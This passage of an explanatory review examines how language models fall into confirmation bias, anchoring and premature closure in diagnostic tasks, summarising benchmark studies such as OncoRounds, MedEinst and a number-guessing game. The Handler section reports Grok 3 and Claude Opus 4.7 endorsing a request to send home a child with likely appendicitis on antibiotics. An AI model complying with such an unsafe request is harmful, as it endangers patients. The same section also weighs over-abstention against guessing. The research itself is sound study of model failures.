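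Reasoning mode raised the success of all three Qwen models but cut their I:C by more than half. They solved more games while testing in a more one-sided way, so the gain did not come from reducing this bias. Among models with reasoning mode, and separately among those without it, models with a higher I:C succeeded more often, but this could be simply because stronger models both test more widely and guess better. The remedies provide better evidence on whether wider testing helps, because they change how the same model behaves.

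### Two remedies from psychology

With Think-in-Opposites, the model is instructed to pick one feature of the example, build a set that is opposite in that respect, and test it. For example, if a game starts with 12, −36, −36 and the model guesses that the last two numbers must be equal, it would next try a set whose last two numbers differ, such as 2, 4, 6. If that set fits the hidden rule, equality is probably irrelevant and the model should drop the guess; if not, equality may be crucial.

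In Dual-Goal, the model has to find two rules instead of one. Sets of three numbers that fit the hidden rule are called DAX, and all others are called MED. In each round, the model states one rule for DAX and one for MED, proposes a set, and receives the answer "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no. A set that would have been a failure in the original game is now an example of MED, which the model also has to describe.

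Jhaveri and colleagues report that the remedies raised average success from 42% to 56%, but those figures match only the six runs with reasoning mode. Across all eleven runs, the average rose from about 32% to about 39%. Without reasoning mode, Think-in-Opposites raised success by about 6 points on average, though it made no difference for Qwen3-8B. Dual-Goal lowered average success by about 6 points in those runs, with worse results for Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and, very slightly, Llama. Qwen3-32B fell from 33% to 10%, and more than half of that loss had appeared by the first guess, before any test. Having to state two rules at once seems to have made the task harder for a model that could not reason first.

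Models with reasoning mode clearly improved, but it is less clear that reduced bias was the reason. Under Dual-Goal, if a model's DAX and MED guesses are opposites, any set it tries as an example of MED will not fit its DAX guess, so I:C can rise without the model trying to disprove anything. Klayman and Ha describe an earlier experiment in which people did much better at Wason's task with the DAX and MED labels, even though they tested fewer sets that did not fit their guess than people usually do. The participants treated the labels as two hypotheses and looked for examples of each.

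The gains from Dual-Goal were also concentrated in one kind of rule. The hidden rule was about sign, such as "all negative", in 15 of the 80 games, but these games accounted for roughly 70% of the extra successes among models with reasoning mode. QwQ-32B went from solving 7% of them to 73%, while its success on rules about number properties, such as "all prime", fell from 76% to 52%. If Dual-Goal corrected one-sided testing in general, it should help more evenly across kinds of rule. Asking for a rule and its opposite may simply make models more likely to consider whether numbers are positive or negative.

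To separate testing rules from thinking of them, Jhaveri and colleagues gave the three Qwen models, in reasoning mode, a list of candidate rules and told them that all were equally likely. Each game allowed only four tests. Think-in-Opposites raised Qwen3-14B's I:C from 0.87 to 1.91, but its success rate stayed at 79.2%. Qwen3-32B's ratio about doubled, and its success rate rose by 2 points. Only Qwen3-8B's success rate rose much, from 68.8% to 78.1%. The researchers think this easier game left less room for improvement. Another possible explanation is that the remedy works in the full game mainly by helping models come up with more candidate rules, which a ready-made list makes unnecessary. If so, the medical counterpart would be a better differential diagnosis rather than better questions.

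Longer reasoning is another possible explanation for the gains, since most models wrote more per turn with the remedies. It cannot fully explain them, because QwQ-32B wrote less with Think-in-Opposites and still gained 9 points.

### Training the habit into a model

A prompt has to be added every time, so the researchers also tried to make the behaviour permanent through distillation, training one model to imitate another's output. The teacher played 1,600 games with the Think-in-Opposites prompt, and the student learned to produce the teacher's tests and reasoning from the ordinary prompt alone. The training data included games the teacher had failed, because the aim was to teach testing rather than particular rules. The final evaluation used hidden rules that were new to the student.

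| Student | Teacher | Games solved | I:C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, with Think-in-Opposites | 21% → 35% | 0.15 → 0.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | Itself, with Think-in-Opposites | 41% → 64% | 0.14 → 0.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, ordinary prompt | 21% → 44% | 0.15 → 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, with Think-in-Opposites | 21% → 59% | 0.15 → 0.38 |

The smaller model's gain from its own output could be due to chance, but the other three gains are clear. Imitating the larger model under the ordinary prompt added 23 points, over half of the best gain, with no clear change in I:C. The remedy added about 15 more.

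Jhaveri and colleagues tested whether the habit carried over to the Blicket test, which psychologists designed to study how children work out causes. Some objects, the "blickets", switch on a machine, and the player must find out which ones they are and whether the machine needs at least one, exactly one or all of them. After training only on the number game, Qwen3-32B solved 77% of these puzzles, up from 57%, and its I:C rose from 0.54 to 0.88. The untrained model solved 86% when given a Think-in-Opposites prompt. None of the trained 8B models improved by more than chance could explain.

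The pattern reversed in mathematics. The models attempted competition problems, and after each wrong answer they were told it was wrong and could try again, up to five times. After training, the 8B model eventually solved 60% of one set, up from 33%, and 40% of another, up from 30%. The 32B model's gains were small enough to be chance. This task measures whether a model changes its approach after being told it is wrong, whereas a model making a diagnosis usually has to detect its own errors. The mathematics test also had no comparison model trained on the same games without Think-in-Opposites, so the improvement may partly reflect extra practice at revising answers.

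### From numbers to patients

Jhaveri and colleagues introduce confirmation bias with the example of a doctor who focuses on symptoms that fit a suspected disease, but their experiments are not medical. Their measure, I:C, would also need changing before anyone could use it for diagnosis. It counts tests that don't fit the model's guess as the good ones, which is right only when the guess is too narrow. They acknowledge Klayman and Ha's objection and reply that the hidden rules in their experiments are generally broad, but several are not, including "all prime" and "all cube numbers". If a model guesses "contains a prime" when the rule is "all prime", testing the set 4, 7, 9 exposes the mistake, but I:C counts that test as a sign of bias.

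In medicine, the suspected disease is often rare, and Klayman and Ha's argument for testing cases that fit the hypothesis is strongest in that situation. Choosing a good medical question also requires knowing how common each answer is under each disease, which the number game does not require. A model that misjudges those frequencies will choose poor questions even if it has no confirmation bias. The game does show that models can keep choosing tests that never challenge a wrong guess, but not how often they do this with patients. It also shows that a short instruction can change the behavior.

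In the migraine case in *MTDiag* and the consultations in *CLIMB*, the questions stayed close to the first disease, which is some evidence of confirmation bias. But a question about the leading diagnosis can also refute it, so knowing which disease a question concerns is not enough to show bias.

*Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (McCabe, Lukens and Huang, 2026) gives a more direct count of confirmatory actions. In it, 12 models diagnosed a simulated espresso machine with one of nine faults. Each turn, the model named a fault, chose one of four actions, such as descaling, and picked a sensor to read. GPT-4.1 then judged whether the action was likely to help confirm the named fault, and labelled about half of the actions confirmatory. The game shows whether the named fault is correct, so McCabe and colleagues see no reason for a rational player to favour confirmatory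 actions. Models chose fewer of them when they had been more uncertain at the start. However, with only four actions available, random choices might also be confirmatory about half the time, and the label does not measure how well an action distinguishes between faults.

Telling a model to look for contrary evidence has mixed effects, and how much of it the model looks at is a poor guide to whether it will reach the right answer. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave models a hypothesis and had them search a balanced set of documents. When told to seek evidence against the leading hypothesis, Qwen opened contrary documents 22.5 points more often and became 23.0 points more accurate. GLM became 30.1 points more accurate, although it opened contrary documents about as often as it did without the instruction. MiniMax opened more contrary documents but became 10.5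 points less accurate.

### Choosing and rewarding better questions

A system can calculate which question to ask instead of relying on an instruction. *MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) describes one built around Llama 3.3-70B. The system lists candidate diagnoses with a confidence for each. It then writes questions meant to refute the leading diagnosis, others meant to support lower-ranked ones, and one exploratory question. It estimates each question's expected information gain, counting closely related diseases as nearly the same, and asks the simulated patient the question with the highest estimate. After the answer, it updates its confidences and repeats the process.

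In one case, a 50-year-old man had severe lower chest pain. The same model with ordinary questioning spent most of its ten questions on the heart, lungs and blood vessels and diagnosed a heart condition. *MedClarify* asked whether the pain spread to his back, whether he had vomited and whether he had drunk alcohol, and correctly diagnosed acute pancreatitis.

In 469 cases whose clinical details the researchers had hidden, a model that chose its questions by calculation scored about 27 points higher than one that asked nothing. Ordinary questioning accounted for about 21 of those points, and the calculated choice added only 5.7. Its advantage over ordinary questioning was larger in some other conditions, reaching 22.8 points when only the imaging results were missing. The calculation also depends on the model's own estimates, so if the model wrongly rates an answer as equally likely under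 two diseases, the calculation will assign no value to the question that could tell them apart.

The timing of questions may also matter. *MeDxAgent* (2026) describes a system that waits 2, 5 or 10 turns before asking questions to separate the leading candidates, because basing questions on a weak early guess can itself lead to anchoring. Better questions help only while the model keeps asking. In OncoRounds, Braitsch and colleagues found that the share of available data that models requested fell from 57% to 26% in the final round.

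Developers can reward informative questions directly during training if they can define "informative". *Improving Interactive Diagnostic Ability of a Large Language Model Agent* (2025) rewards a questioning model according to how much each answer changes the output of a separate diagnostic model. Test A from the earlier example would usually receive almost no reward, and test B a large one. But the reward is just as large when the output shifts towards the wrong disease, so it can also encourage misleading questions.

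*ProMed* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, which can discourage bad questions as well as encourage good ones. It scores questions by their Shapley information gain, a game-theory measure that credits each question for what it adds in combination with others. The combination matters because two answers that reveal little separately can be decisive together.

*Grounded in Reality* (2025) argues that nobody can calculate information gain directly in an open-ended consultation, because there is no complete list of possible conditions with their probabilities. Its method trains models to seek the information that experts went on to ask for in recorded conversations. *Dr. Assistant* (2026) rewards a model when its reasoning and questions resemble reference examples. Both approaches avoid estimating probabilities, but a model trained on experts' questions may also learn the experts' bias. If a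 doctor in the records asked only about the disease they first suspected, the training would reward the model for doing the same. ALFA, a method that *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) summarises, addresses this more directly by training models for several qualities, including avoiding bias in the differential diagnosis.

None of these rewards quite measures whether an answer could overturn the leading diagnosis. To calculate that, a developer needs the probability of each answer under each disease. Simulated patients make this possible because the program that creates them sets those probabilities. However, a model trained on them could learn symptom rates that do not hold for real patients.

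## Stopping before the evidence is in

A model can ask good questions and still fail by asking too few. OncoRounds, the blood-cancer test, measures this directly by recording which findings were available in each round and which the model requested. A haematologist wrote its 20 complex cases, and Braitsch and colleagues ran 32 models through three rounds of each. At the end of every round, a model had to submit a diagnosis, a differential and a treatment plan, which five copies of GPT-5 Mini marked by majority vote.

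| | Outpatient visit | Hospital work-up | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Share of available data obtained | 56.8% | 56.7% | 25.7% |
| Diagnosis correct | 48.7% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Diagnosis partly correct | 34.3% | 48.7% | 46.8% |
| Diagnosis incorrect | 17.0% | 6.7% | 11.6% |

The drop in the final round matters because that round held the genetic results, which often determine how to treat a blood cancer.

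Models that obtained more of the available data tended to have higher overall scores (correlation 0.69). The scores ranged from 40.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 68.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. This correlation doesn't establish that more requests would have helped any particular model, since a more capable model may both request more and interpret the results better. Llama came last even though it made 7.5 requests in the first round, which was exactly the average. GPT-5 Mini made about one request per case in the final round and came tenth, although being judged by copies of itself may have raised its score.

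The instructions may also have caused part of the drop. In the last round, the instructions were to provide a definitive diagnosis and treatment plan, and some models took this to mean they could no longer request anything. In one leukaemia case, Gemini 3.1 Pro considered asking for the genetic results but concluded, "I must solve." It then based its treatment plan on an FLT3 gene mutation that no result had shown. The results it skipped would have shown a mutation in a different gene, TP53.

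### A test named but not ordered

The clearest example of early commitment is the case of a 32-year-old woman with a large mass in her chest and a history of Hodgkin lymphoma. By the final round, the model GPT-OSS 20B had diagnosed diffuse large B-cell lymphoma (DLBCL), an aggressive cancer of the immune system. It wrote in its reasoning that rearrangements in two genes, MYC and BCL2, would require more intensive treatment, and that it needed to request FISH, a laboratory test that detects them. It did not have the result, so it wrote that "we can assume it's classic DLBCL", the ordinary form of the disease, and recommended the standard drug combination.

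The patient had both rearrangements, and the standard treatment would have been too weak. Claude Haiku 4.5 and MiniMax M2.1 obtained the FISH result, made the correct diagnosis and recommended more intensive treatment.

This is premature closure in the strict sense. GPT-OSS 20B had named the decisive test and explained how the result would change the treatment, so it did not lack the relevant knowledge. It also had no contrary finding to misread.

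### Were the models anchored?

Braitsch and colleagues also report "pronounced diagnostic anchoring", based on how diagnoses changed between the first and last rounds. They had complete results for 630 model-case pairs.

| First-round diagnosis | Correct at the end | Not fully correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (307) | 151 (49.2%) | 156 (50.8%) |
| Wrong or partly correct (323) | 111 (34.4%) | 212 (65.6%) |

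The paper states that incorrect diagnoses persisted at nearly twice the rate of correct ones, but its own counts give 65.6% against 49.2%, a ratio of only about 1.3. Just over half of the models' correct first diagnoses also ended up not fully correct, so starting with an incorrect diagnosis raised the chance of ending without a fully correct one by about 15 points.

Differences between the cases could account for much of that gap. In seven of the 20 cases, no more than six models gave a correct first diagnosis, and those seven cases produced about 200 of the 323 poor starts. If a case is hard in every round, models will tend to get both the first and last diagnoses wrong, even if the first has no influence on the last. In one of the seven, two models gave the expected first answer, leukaemia following earlier cancer treatment, although the detailed treatment history only became available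 in the final round.

The final round also required a more specific diagnosis. In one case, the expected first answer was "myelodysplastic syndrome", a bone marrow disorder. By the end, a fully correct answer had to name acute myeloid leukaemia, its subtype, complex chromosome changes and risk category, and say that it had relapsed or resisted treatment. Of the 29 models that started correctly, 26 lost full credit. According to Braitsch and colleagues, the models had appropriately changed their diagnosis to leukaemia, which is the opposite of anchoring. In another case, the expected diagnosis stayed almost the same, and all 30 models that started correctly also finished correctly.

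Braitsch and colleagues acknowledge that the standard rose, and argue that the models anchored on an initial level of detail rather than on a wrong disease. But a model can also omit a detail because it never requested the result. In the leukaemia case, Kimi K2 Thinking described the chromosome report as "critical" in its reasoning but did not request it, because it had been instructed to give a definitive diagnosis. It lost credit partly for omitting the chromosome changes.

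The models' written reasoning provides little further evidence of anchoring. Claude Opus 4.6 annotated 1,008 pieces of reasoning from 17 models and found a cognitive bias or other reasoning fault in 89 of them (8.8%). The share of flawed answers was much higher, but the annotation scheme excluded incomplete work-ups, missed findings and wrong diagnoses. Anchoring would probably have appeared more often if it had caused most of the persistent errors, unless it doesn't show in written reasoning.

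Some of the labels are also doubtful. MiniMax M2.5 correctly diagnosed multiple myeloma but missed a second bone marrow disease, much as GPT-5.6 often missed a second disease in *CLIMB*. The error is labeled high-severity search satisficing, although the annotation includes a note that MiniMax M2.5 could not get the bone marrow results.

Models varied greatly in how often they corrected a poor first diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its own and Claude Opus 4.6 seven of eight, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

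### Good final diagnoses, incomplete differentials

A model that considers too few alternatives has less reason to keep looking. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) argue that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers". They gave 21 models 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each vignette went in stages from the differential through testing to the final diagnosis and treatment, and the models' earlier answers stayed in the context. At each stage, the models had to identify every correct option and no incorrect ones.

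By that standard, the models often failed more than 80% of the questions about the differential. They did best on the final diagnosis. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, reports accuracy of more than 90% there when the models had all the pertinent information.

The scoring exaggerates the contrast between the differential and the final diagnosis. With partial credit, accuracy on the differential was around 75%, according to physician Peter Attia's website. If a model judges each of six options correctly 75% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all six right only 18% of the time. A final diagnosis is usually a single item, so it is much easier to get completely right.

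The scoring also cannot show that models narrow to a single answer, because it marks a differential wrong whether it has an extra disease or is missing one. A model that never narrowed its list would fail too. Counting missing and extra diseases separately would distinguish the two errors.

Rao and colleagues turned off web search and, where the setting existed, reasoning mode. Models built for reasoning still scored higher than the others, 0.76 against 0.67, on an index that rewards even performance across the five question types. The researchers did not test clinicians, and the models may have seen the public vignettes during training. Like any staged test, the study also cannot show whether a model would stop looking for evidence too soon.

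### Questions that models should not have answered

Handler and colleagues define premature closure much more widely, as inappropriate commitment under uncertainty. It includes giving an answer or advice when it would be safer to ask for clarification, abstain, refer the patient to urgent care or refuse. They tested five models in three settings, each with an ordinary prompt and a safety prompt.

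The multiple-choice setting used 500 MedQA questions and 490 questions from AfriMed-QA, which draws on African medical schools, with the correct option removed from half of each set. Both prompts allowed the models to abstain. The open-ended setting used 861 questions from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with physician-written scoring criteria. The third setting used 191 adversarial requests that physicians wrote to provoke unsafe answers. The table shows how often each model committed inappropriately, first with the ordinary prompt and then with the safety prompt.

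| Setting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Grok 3 | DeepSeek R1 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 55% → 48% | 64% → 42% | 75% → 29% | 78% → 53% | 81% → 65% |
| AfriMed-QA | 53% → 45% | 68% → 47% | 73% → 34% | 74% → 48% | 82% → 66% |
| HealthBench | 34% → 28% | 21% → 16% | 24% → 16% | 45% → 38% | 25% → 19% |
| Adversarial requests | 77% → 62% | 74% → 54% | 90% → 76% | 91% → 82% | 59% → 51% |

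For multiple-choice questions, the safety prompt instructed models to abstain unless they were highly confident that an option was clearly correct. In the other settings, it instructed them to recommend immediate care if a situation might be urgent and to express uncertainty when they lacked information.

The safety prompt helped every model in every setting. On the multiple-choice questions that still had a correct option, it lowered accuracy by an average of only 1.0 point in four of the models. Grok 3, which improved the most on the unanswerable questions, lost more. On HealthBench questions that contained enough information, the models asked for clarification or urged further care in an average of 3.5% of answers with either prompt, so the safety prompt did not make them broadly evasive.

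How much of this is premature closure depends on the definition. In the multiple-choice setting, the model has the whole case, and only the correct option is missing. The test therefore measures whether a model will reject every option, not whether it stops searching too soon. *MedQA* also includes questions about treatment, where the second-best option may be reasonable when the best is missing.

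The HealthBench rates depend heavily on one category, questions that lacked context but showed no obvious danger. The models committed inappropriately in 73–96% of answers to these questions, compared with 5–36% when questions lacking context showed signs of urgency. In one low-risk example, a patient described recurrent hand tremors. Grok 3, given the ordinary prompt, offered a detailed differential and some interim advice, then recommended follow-up care. Handler and colleagues present this as premature closure because the model answered without enough context.

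Under the narrower clinical definition, a detailed differential is close to the opposite of stopping early. A long list of possible causes may still be a poor answer for a worried patient, and Grok 3's reply met far more of the physicians' criteria with the safety prompt, when it put seeing a healthcare provider first. But the improvement was in the advice, and nothing in the example suggests that the model had settled on a cause. The ordinary prompt also specified "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response", which would discourage clarifying questions.

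Some models failed differently on an adversarial request about a five-year-old with three days of sharp pain in the lower right abdomen, fever and other classic signs of appendicitis. The user asked for notes to send the child home with antibiotics. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused, but Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the plan with both prompts, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the most likely diagnosis. These two models had enough evidence and could interpret it, so the problem was that they complied with an unsafe request.

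Two of the tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, also served as judges for the open-ended settings, and the published rates come from GPT-5.4's ratings. The two judges agreed fairly strongly, with a kappa of 0.685. But by its own ratings, GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate of premature closure on HealthBench, so human judges need to confirm the ranking there.

### What happens when a model has to wait

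Feng and colleagues test stopping too soon more directly, because each of their cases has a marked point at which the evidence becomes sufficient. Seven models answered before that point in 24.6–99.1% of cases without reasoning mode and in 94.1–99.7% with it. Six of the seven were also less accurate with reasoning mode. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the cases it answered fell from 59.2% to 13.9%.

Reasoning improved performance in several other experiments, so its effect probably depends on the task. Developers often train reasoning on problems that contain everything needed for a solution, and a model trained this way may treat an answer as the natural end of its reasoning. Braitsch and colleagues similarly suggest that models fail in OncoRounds because their training data consists mostly of complete cases and rarely shows anyone gathering the information.

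To find out whether early answers caused errors, Feng and colleagues reran the cases that each model had answered too soon. They converted any answer before the marked point into a decision to wait. From that point on, the model could answer or wait. Accuracy in these cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 points across nine models.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison between premature and timely diagnoses. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a test with psychiatric cases, found that timely diagnoses were more accurate, but the cases that models diagnosed on time may also have been easier. In the same test, telling models that they could abstain helped only a little.

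A doctor could not apply Feng and colleagues' remedy directly, because finding the marked point requires knowing the correct diagnosis. Waiting also carried no penalty in their test.

Models can also wait too long. Claude Opus 4.8 answered early in only 11.3% of cases but never answered in 59.8%, which left it with an accuracy of 34.2%. It was also one of the three models that had marked where the evidence became sufficient. It could evidently identify sufficient evidence when asked to, but often did not act on it when working through a case.

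### What a stopping rule should weigh

At any point in a case, a model can commit to a diagnosis, gather more evidence or pass the case to someone else. Another test is worth ordering when

cost of the test < expected harm of stopping now − expected harm after the test

Another test can bring expense, delay, discomfort and risk. In the earlier example of two tests for a breathless patient, heart failure was twice as likely as miliary tuberculosis. A doctor who diagnoses heart failure without further testing will be wrong 33% of the time. Test B lowers that to 23% on average. If the two possible misdiagnoses are equally harmful, test B is worth ordering as long as its total burden is less than a tenth of the harm from a misdiagnosis. Test A cannot change the leading diagnosis, so on its own it is not worth ordering.

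The calculation changes if missing tuberculosis does five times as much harm as missing heart failure. A doctor who had to decide immediately should then treat for tuberculosis, even though heart failure is more likely, and test B becomes worth three times as much as before.

Refusing to answer also has a cost, since the patient may go without care or wait for it. If a correct answer does no harm, a model should answer when

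probability of being right > 1 − (harm of refusing ÷ harm of a wrong answer)

If an exam gives no marks for either a blank or a wrong answer, the two do equal harm, so the confidence threshold for answering is zero and it always makes sense to guess. Handler and colleagues went to the opposite extreme in their safety prompt, which read, "It is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess." Taken literally, this treats refusal as harmless, so a model would answer only when certain. If refusing does a tenth as much harm as a wrong answer, the threshold is 90%.

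These rules depend on accurate probabilities, which language models often do not provide. Feng and colleagues measured the average gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy. It was 31 to 78 points in the seven models without reasoning mode and 40 to 90 points with it. A confidence threshold would do little to prevent early stopping when a model assigns almost full confidence to its wrong answers.

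*MoBayes* (2026) describes a system that avoids this problem by using the language model only for the conversation, while a separate Bayesian program calculates the probabilities. After asking a minimum number of questions, the system commits to the leading disease once its probability passes a set threshold. If no disease passes the threshold within a fixed number of turns, the system abstains. A clinic can raise the threshold to reduce errors, but this leaves more patients without a diagnosis. A single threshold also does not account for how dangerous the remaining alternatives are or whether another question could change the result.

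*The Curious Language Model* (2025) proposes a framework in which the model answers when it is confident enough and otherwise takes the step expected to reduce its uncertainty most, taking into account the money tests cost and the time reflection takes. *Safe to Stop?* (2026) presents CROS, which adds the option of deferring. CROS looks for the rule with the lowest expected cost in a limited set, where each rule combines a threshold with a limit on how long to continue. It then uses statistical tests on calibration cases to guarantee a limit on the risk. Such guarantees normally hold only for patients similar to those in the calibration cases, so a hospital with different patients would have to repeat the tests.

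Feng and colleagues instead tested a system that checks the evidence for a diagnosis before submitting it. The system retrieves notes, compiled from other case reports, on how to distinguish the candidate diseases. When the model proposes a diagnosis, a separate call to the same model reviews it, and a program checks that the cited findings appear in the patient's record. The system doesn't submit the diagnosis until it passes both checks. Accuracy rose in five models, by between 12.0 and 51.1 percentage points. The share of cases in which Qwen3.8-27B answered early fell from 50.2% to 14.9%, and its accuracy rose from 60.9% to 75.6%.

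Only part of this gain came from better stopping. In a trial on 200 cases, removing the retrieved notes lowered accuracy by 9.0 to 14.5 points, while removing the review lowered it by 3.5 to 9.0 points. The largest gain was in Claude Opus 4.8, mainly because the model answered more cases. The share it left unanswered fell from 59.8% to 8.4%, while its early answers hardly changed.

None of these rules separates starting treatment from ending the search for a diagnosis, although a doctor often has to start treatment long before the search is over. In OncoRounds, Kimi K2 Thinking diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia in a 78-year-old man and planned antibiotics and fluids without requesting any blood tests. Treating the shock immediately was appropriate, but a blood count, which could have been done while the antibiotics were running, would have shown that he also had leukaemia.

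## Familiar case patterns and the model's own written reasoning

Researchers have proposed two main reasons why models settle on a diagnosis early. One is that the case resembles a pattern that appeared many times in the training data. The other is that the model's own earlier words, which stay in its context, lead it back to the same conclusion.

### Findings that rule out the familiar answer

A dry cough is a well-known side effect of ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood pressure drug. The physician Peter Farag built an informal test around this pattern. His prompt describes a woman with asthma and recent weight gain who started coughing two months ago. She then saw her doctor for a check-up, forgot to mention the cough, and left with a prescription for the ACE inhibitor enalapril. The model has to ask questions until it is confident about what triggered the cough.

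Polevikov (2026), in *The Cough That Broke 12 LLMs*, reports that all eight models Farag tried in September 2025 named enalapril as the cause of a cough that began before the patient took the drug, and that none of them asked a question. When he repeated the test on 13 models in March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was always right, Grok 4.20 was sometimes right and the other 11 always failed. A single prompt cannot show how common such errors are. Farag's expected answer, silent acid reflux, also does not follow from the prompt, since asthma could cause a cough too, but the order of events is enough to rule out enalapril.

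Psychologists call this kind of error the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar feature of a problem triggers a habitual solution that gets in the way of a better one. It comes from previous cases, whereas anchoring comes from the first findings in the present case. In Bayesian terms, familiarity sets the starting odds, and high starting odds for a common explanation are usually right. However, a finding that is impossible under a diagnosis should rule it out, however high its starting odds. For example, enalapril cannot have caused a cough that began before the first dose, so that timing has a likelihood ratio of zero and reduces the odds that enalapril is the cause to zero.

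Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions designed to provoke this effect. In one, a patient who has no brain is on a blood thinner, is lethargic and has an abnormal EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity). These findings would normally suggest a brain bleed, and GPT-4o still treated the abnormal EEG as a sign of possible bleeding. The correct choice was to ask for more history, because the lethargy might be long-standing. Another question involves measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 answered that the pressure should be rechecked and wrongly claimed that special cuffs can measure it on the forehead.

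Five physicians averaged 66% on the questions. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. Newer models have since replaced all four.

These scores do not establish that familiarity caused the errors. The questions have no matching versions without the twist, so a model could have failed for other reasons. In 53 of the 100 questions, one option was to seek more information, so the scores partly reflect how willing a model is to put off answering. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet validated the questions as a measure of the Einstellung effect.

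Their data also suggest that the models and the physicians found different questions hard. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51% on the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, almost the same as its 52% overall. If the same traps had misled both, the model should have scored lower on these questions, but 20 are too few to be sure.

### Pairs of cases that differ in one finding

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison that mARC-QA lacks. It contains 5,383 pairs of cases built from DDXPlus, the collection of synthetic patients that *CLIMB* also used. Each pair has an original case and an altered one, in which a language model replaced the key evidence for the original diagnosis with evidence for a competing diagnosis. A pair was included only if at least two of three other models agreed that the altered case pointed to the new diagnosis. Four physicians reviewed 1,500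 pairs and approved 96.1%.

In one pair, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden, knife-like chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen. Someone in his family has had a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. In the original case he has also had one, and the correct diagnosis is another pneumothorax. In the altered case he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that often forms in the leg, and the correct diagnosis is a clot in the lung. Chen and colleagues' baseline model diagnosed pneumothorax both times.

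The main measure, the bias trap rate, is the share of pairs in which the model repeated its diagnosis of the original case for the altered one, counting only pairs in which it had solved the original. Readers can work out the other outcomes from the published figures.

| Model | Original cases solved | Altered case also solved | Original diagnosis repeated | Some other wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
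| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 29.1% | 51.9% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 20.5% | 60.9% | 18.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 29.4% | 43.0% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 26.8% | 46.1% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 29.5% | 43.5% | 27.1% |

(The last three columns are shares of the pairs whose original case the model solved.)

Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models learn common patterns so well that they fail to notice contrary evidence, citing the high trap rates of GPT-5 and Gemini. The table offers little support for this. GPT-5 repeated the original diagnosis more often than Claude did, but the two models solved the same share of altered cases, and Claude's errors were spread over more diseases.

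All five models made poor use of the altered finding, but the familiar pattern may not be the cause. Chen and colleagues chose cases in which the correct disease and its closest rival were almost equally likely according to the source data. If a model ignores the decisive finding and leans towards pneumothorax for some unrelated reason, it will solve the original case and fail the altered one, and the pair will count as a trap. If it leans the other way, it will fail the original, and the pair will be left out of the trap rate. A model that does not know what the finding means would therefore have a high trap rate without any Einstellung effect. Asking the model about the finding on its own would help to distinguish this lack of knowledge from an Einstellung effect.

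The altered finding is also less decisive than the missing brain in mARC-QA. A previous clot makes a clot in the lung more likely, but it does not rule out pneumothorax in a young smoker with a family history of it, so a doctor would order a scan.

GPT-5's written reasoning gives some idea of how it went wrong. In about 35% of its errors it never mentioned the key finding, in 43% it mentioned the finding but analysed it too little, and in 22% it explained the finding away. The paper describes the last two figures as shares of only the errors in which GPT-5 mentioned the finding, but the three figures add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of all errors. Another copy of GPT-5 sorted the errors, and human experts checked some of its classifications.

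Chen and colleagues also built a remedy, ECR-Agent, around Qwen3-32B. It lists five candidate diagnoses, separately extracts the patient's findings, and then looks up evidence that distinguishes the candidates. It marks down any candidate whose expected findings are missing. It draws on 853 training cases from the same collection, which it had worked through with corrections from GPT-5. The share of original cases solved rose from 40.3% to 69.5%, and the trap rate fell from 43.5% to 33.8%.

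Most of that improvement came from better diagnosis in general. When the system had solved the original case, it also solved the altered version 34.8% of the time, up from 29.5%. Without the training cases, the rate was 35.9%, so those cases helped with the originals but not with overriding a familiar answer. The system also reached the right diagnosis in the chest-pain case, but its reasoning was faulty. It treated the earlier clot as ruling out pneumothorax and said the patient had a past pneumothorax, a detail the alteration had removed.

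### Explanations based on training

Kim and colleagues suggest that the errors come from the way models learn. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, so it learns to favour continuations that are common in its training text, such as "brain bleed" after "anticoagulant". This is plausible, but their experiment does not test it. A direct test would count how often each pairing appears in the training text and check whether more frequent pairings produce more errors. Outsiders cannot do this for most leading models, but they could for OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish the training data.

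Braitsch and colleagues suggest that models are poor at gathering information because they learn from complete cases. They have not tested this, but they point out that inexperienced doctors, who learn in a similar way, make the same mistakes. They doubt that larger models alone will solve the problem, partly because no model in OncoRounds scored above about 68%. But that is only the best score among the models they tested, and newer models tended to score higher (correlation 0.51).

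### Earlier answers that stay in the conversation

Familiar patterns can affect a model before it has written anything. The second explanation applies once the model's first answer has become part of its input.

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this outside medicine. They split each of 600 instructions for tasks such as programming and arithmetic into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. One problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it receives the melting rate will give three hours instead of the correct five.

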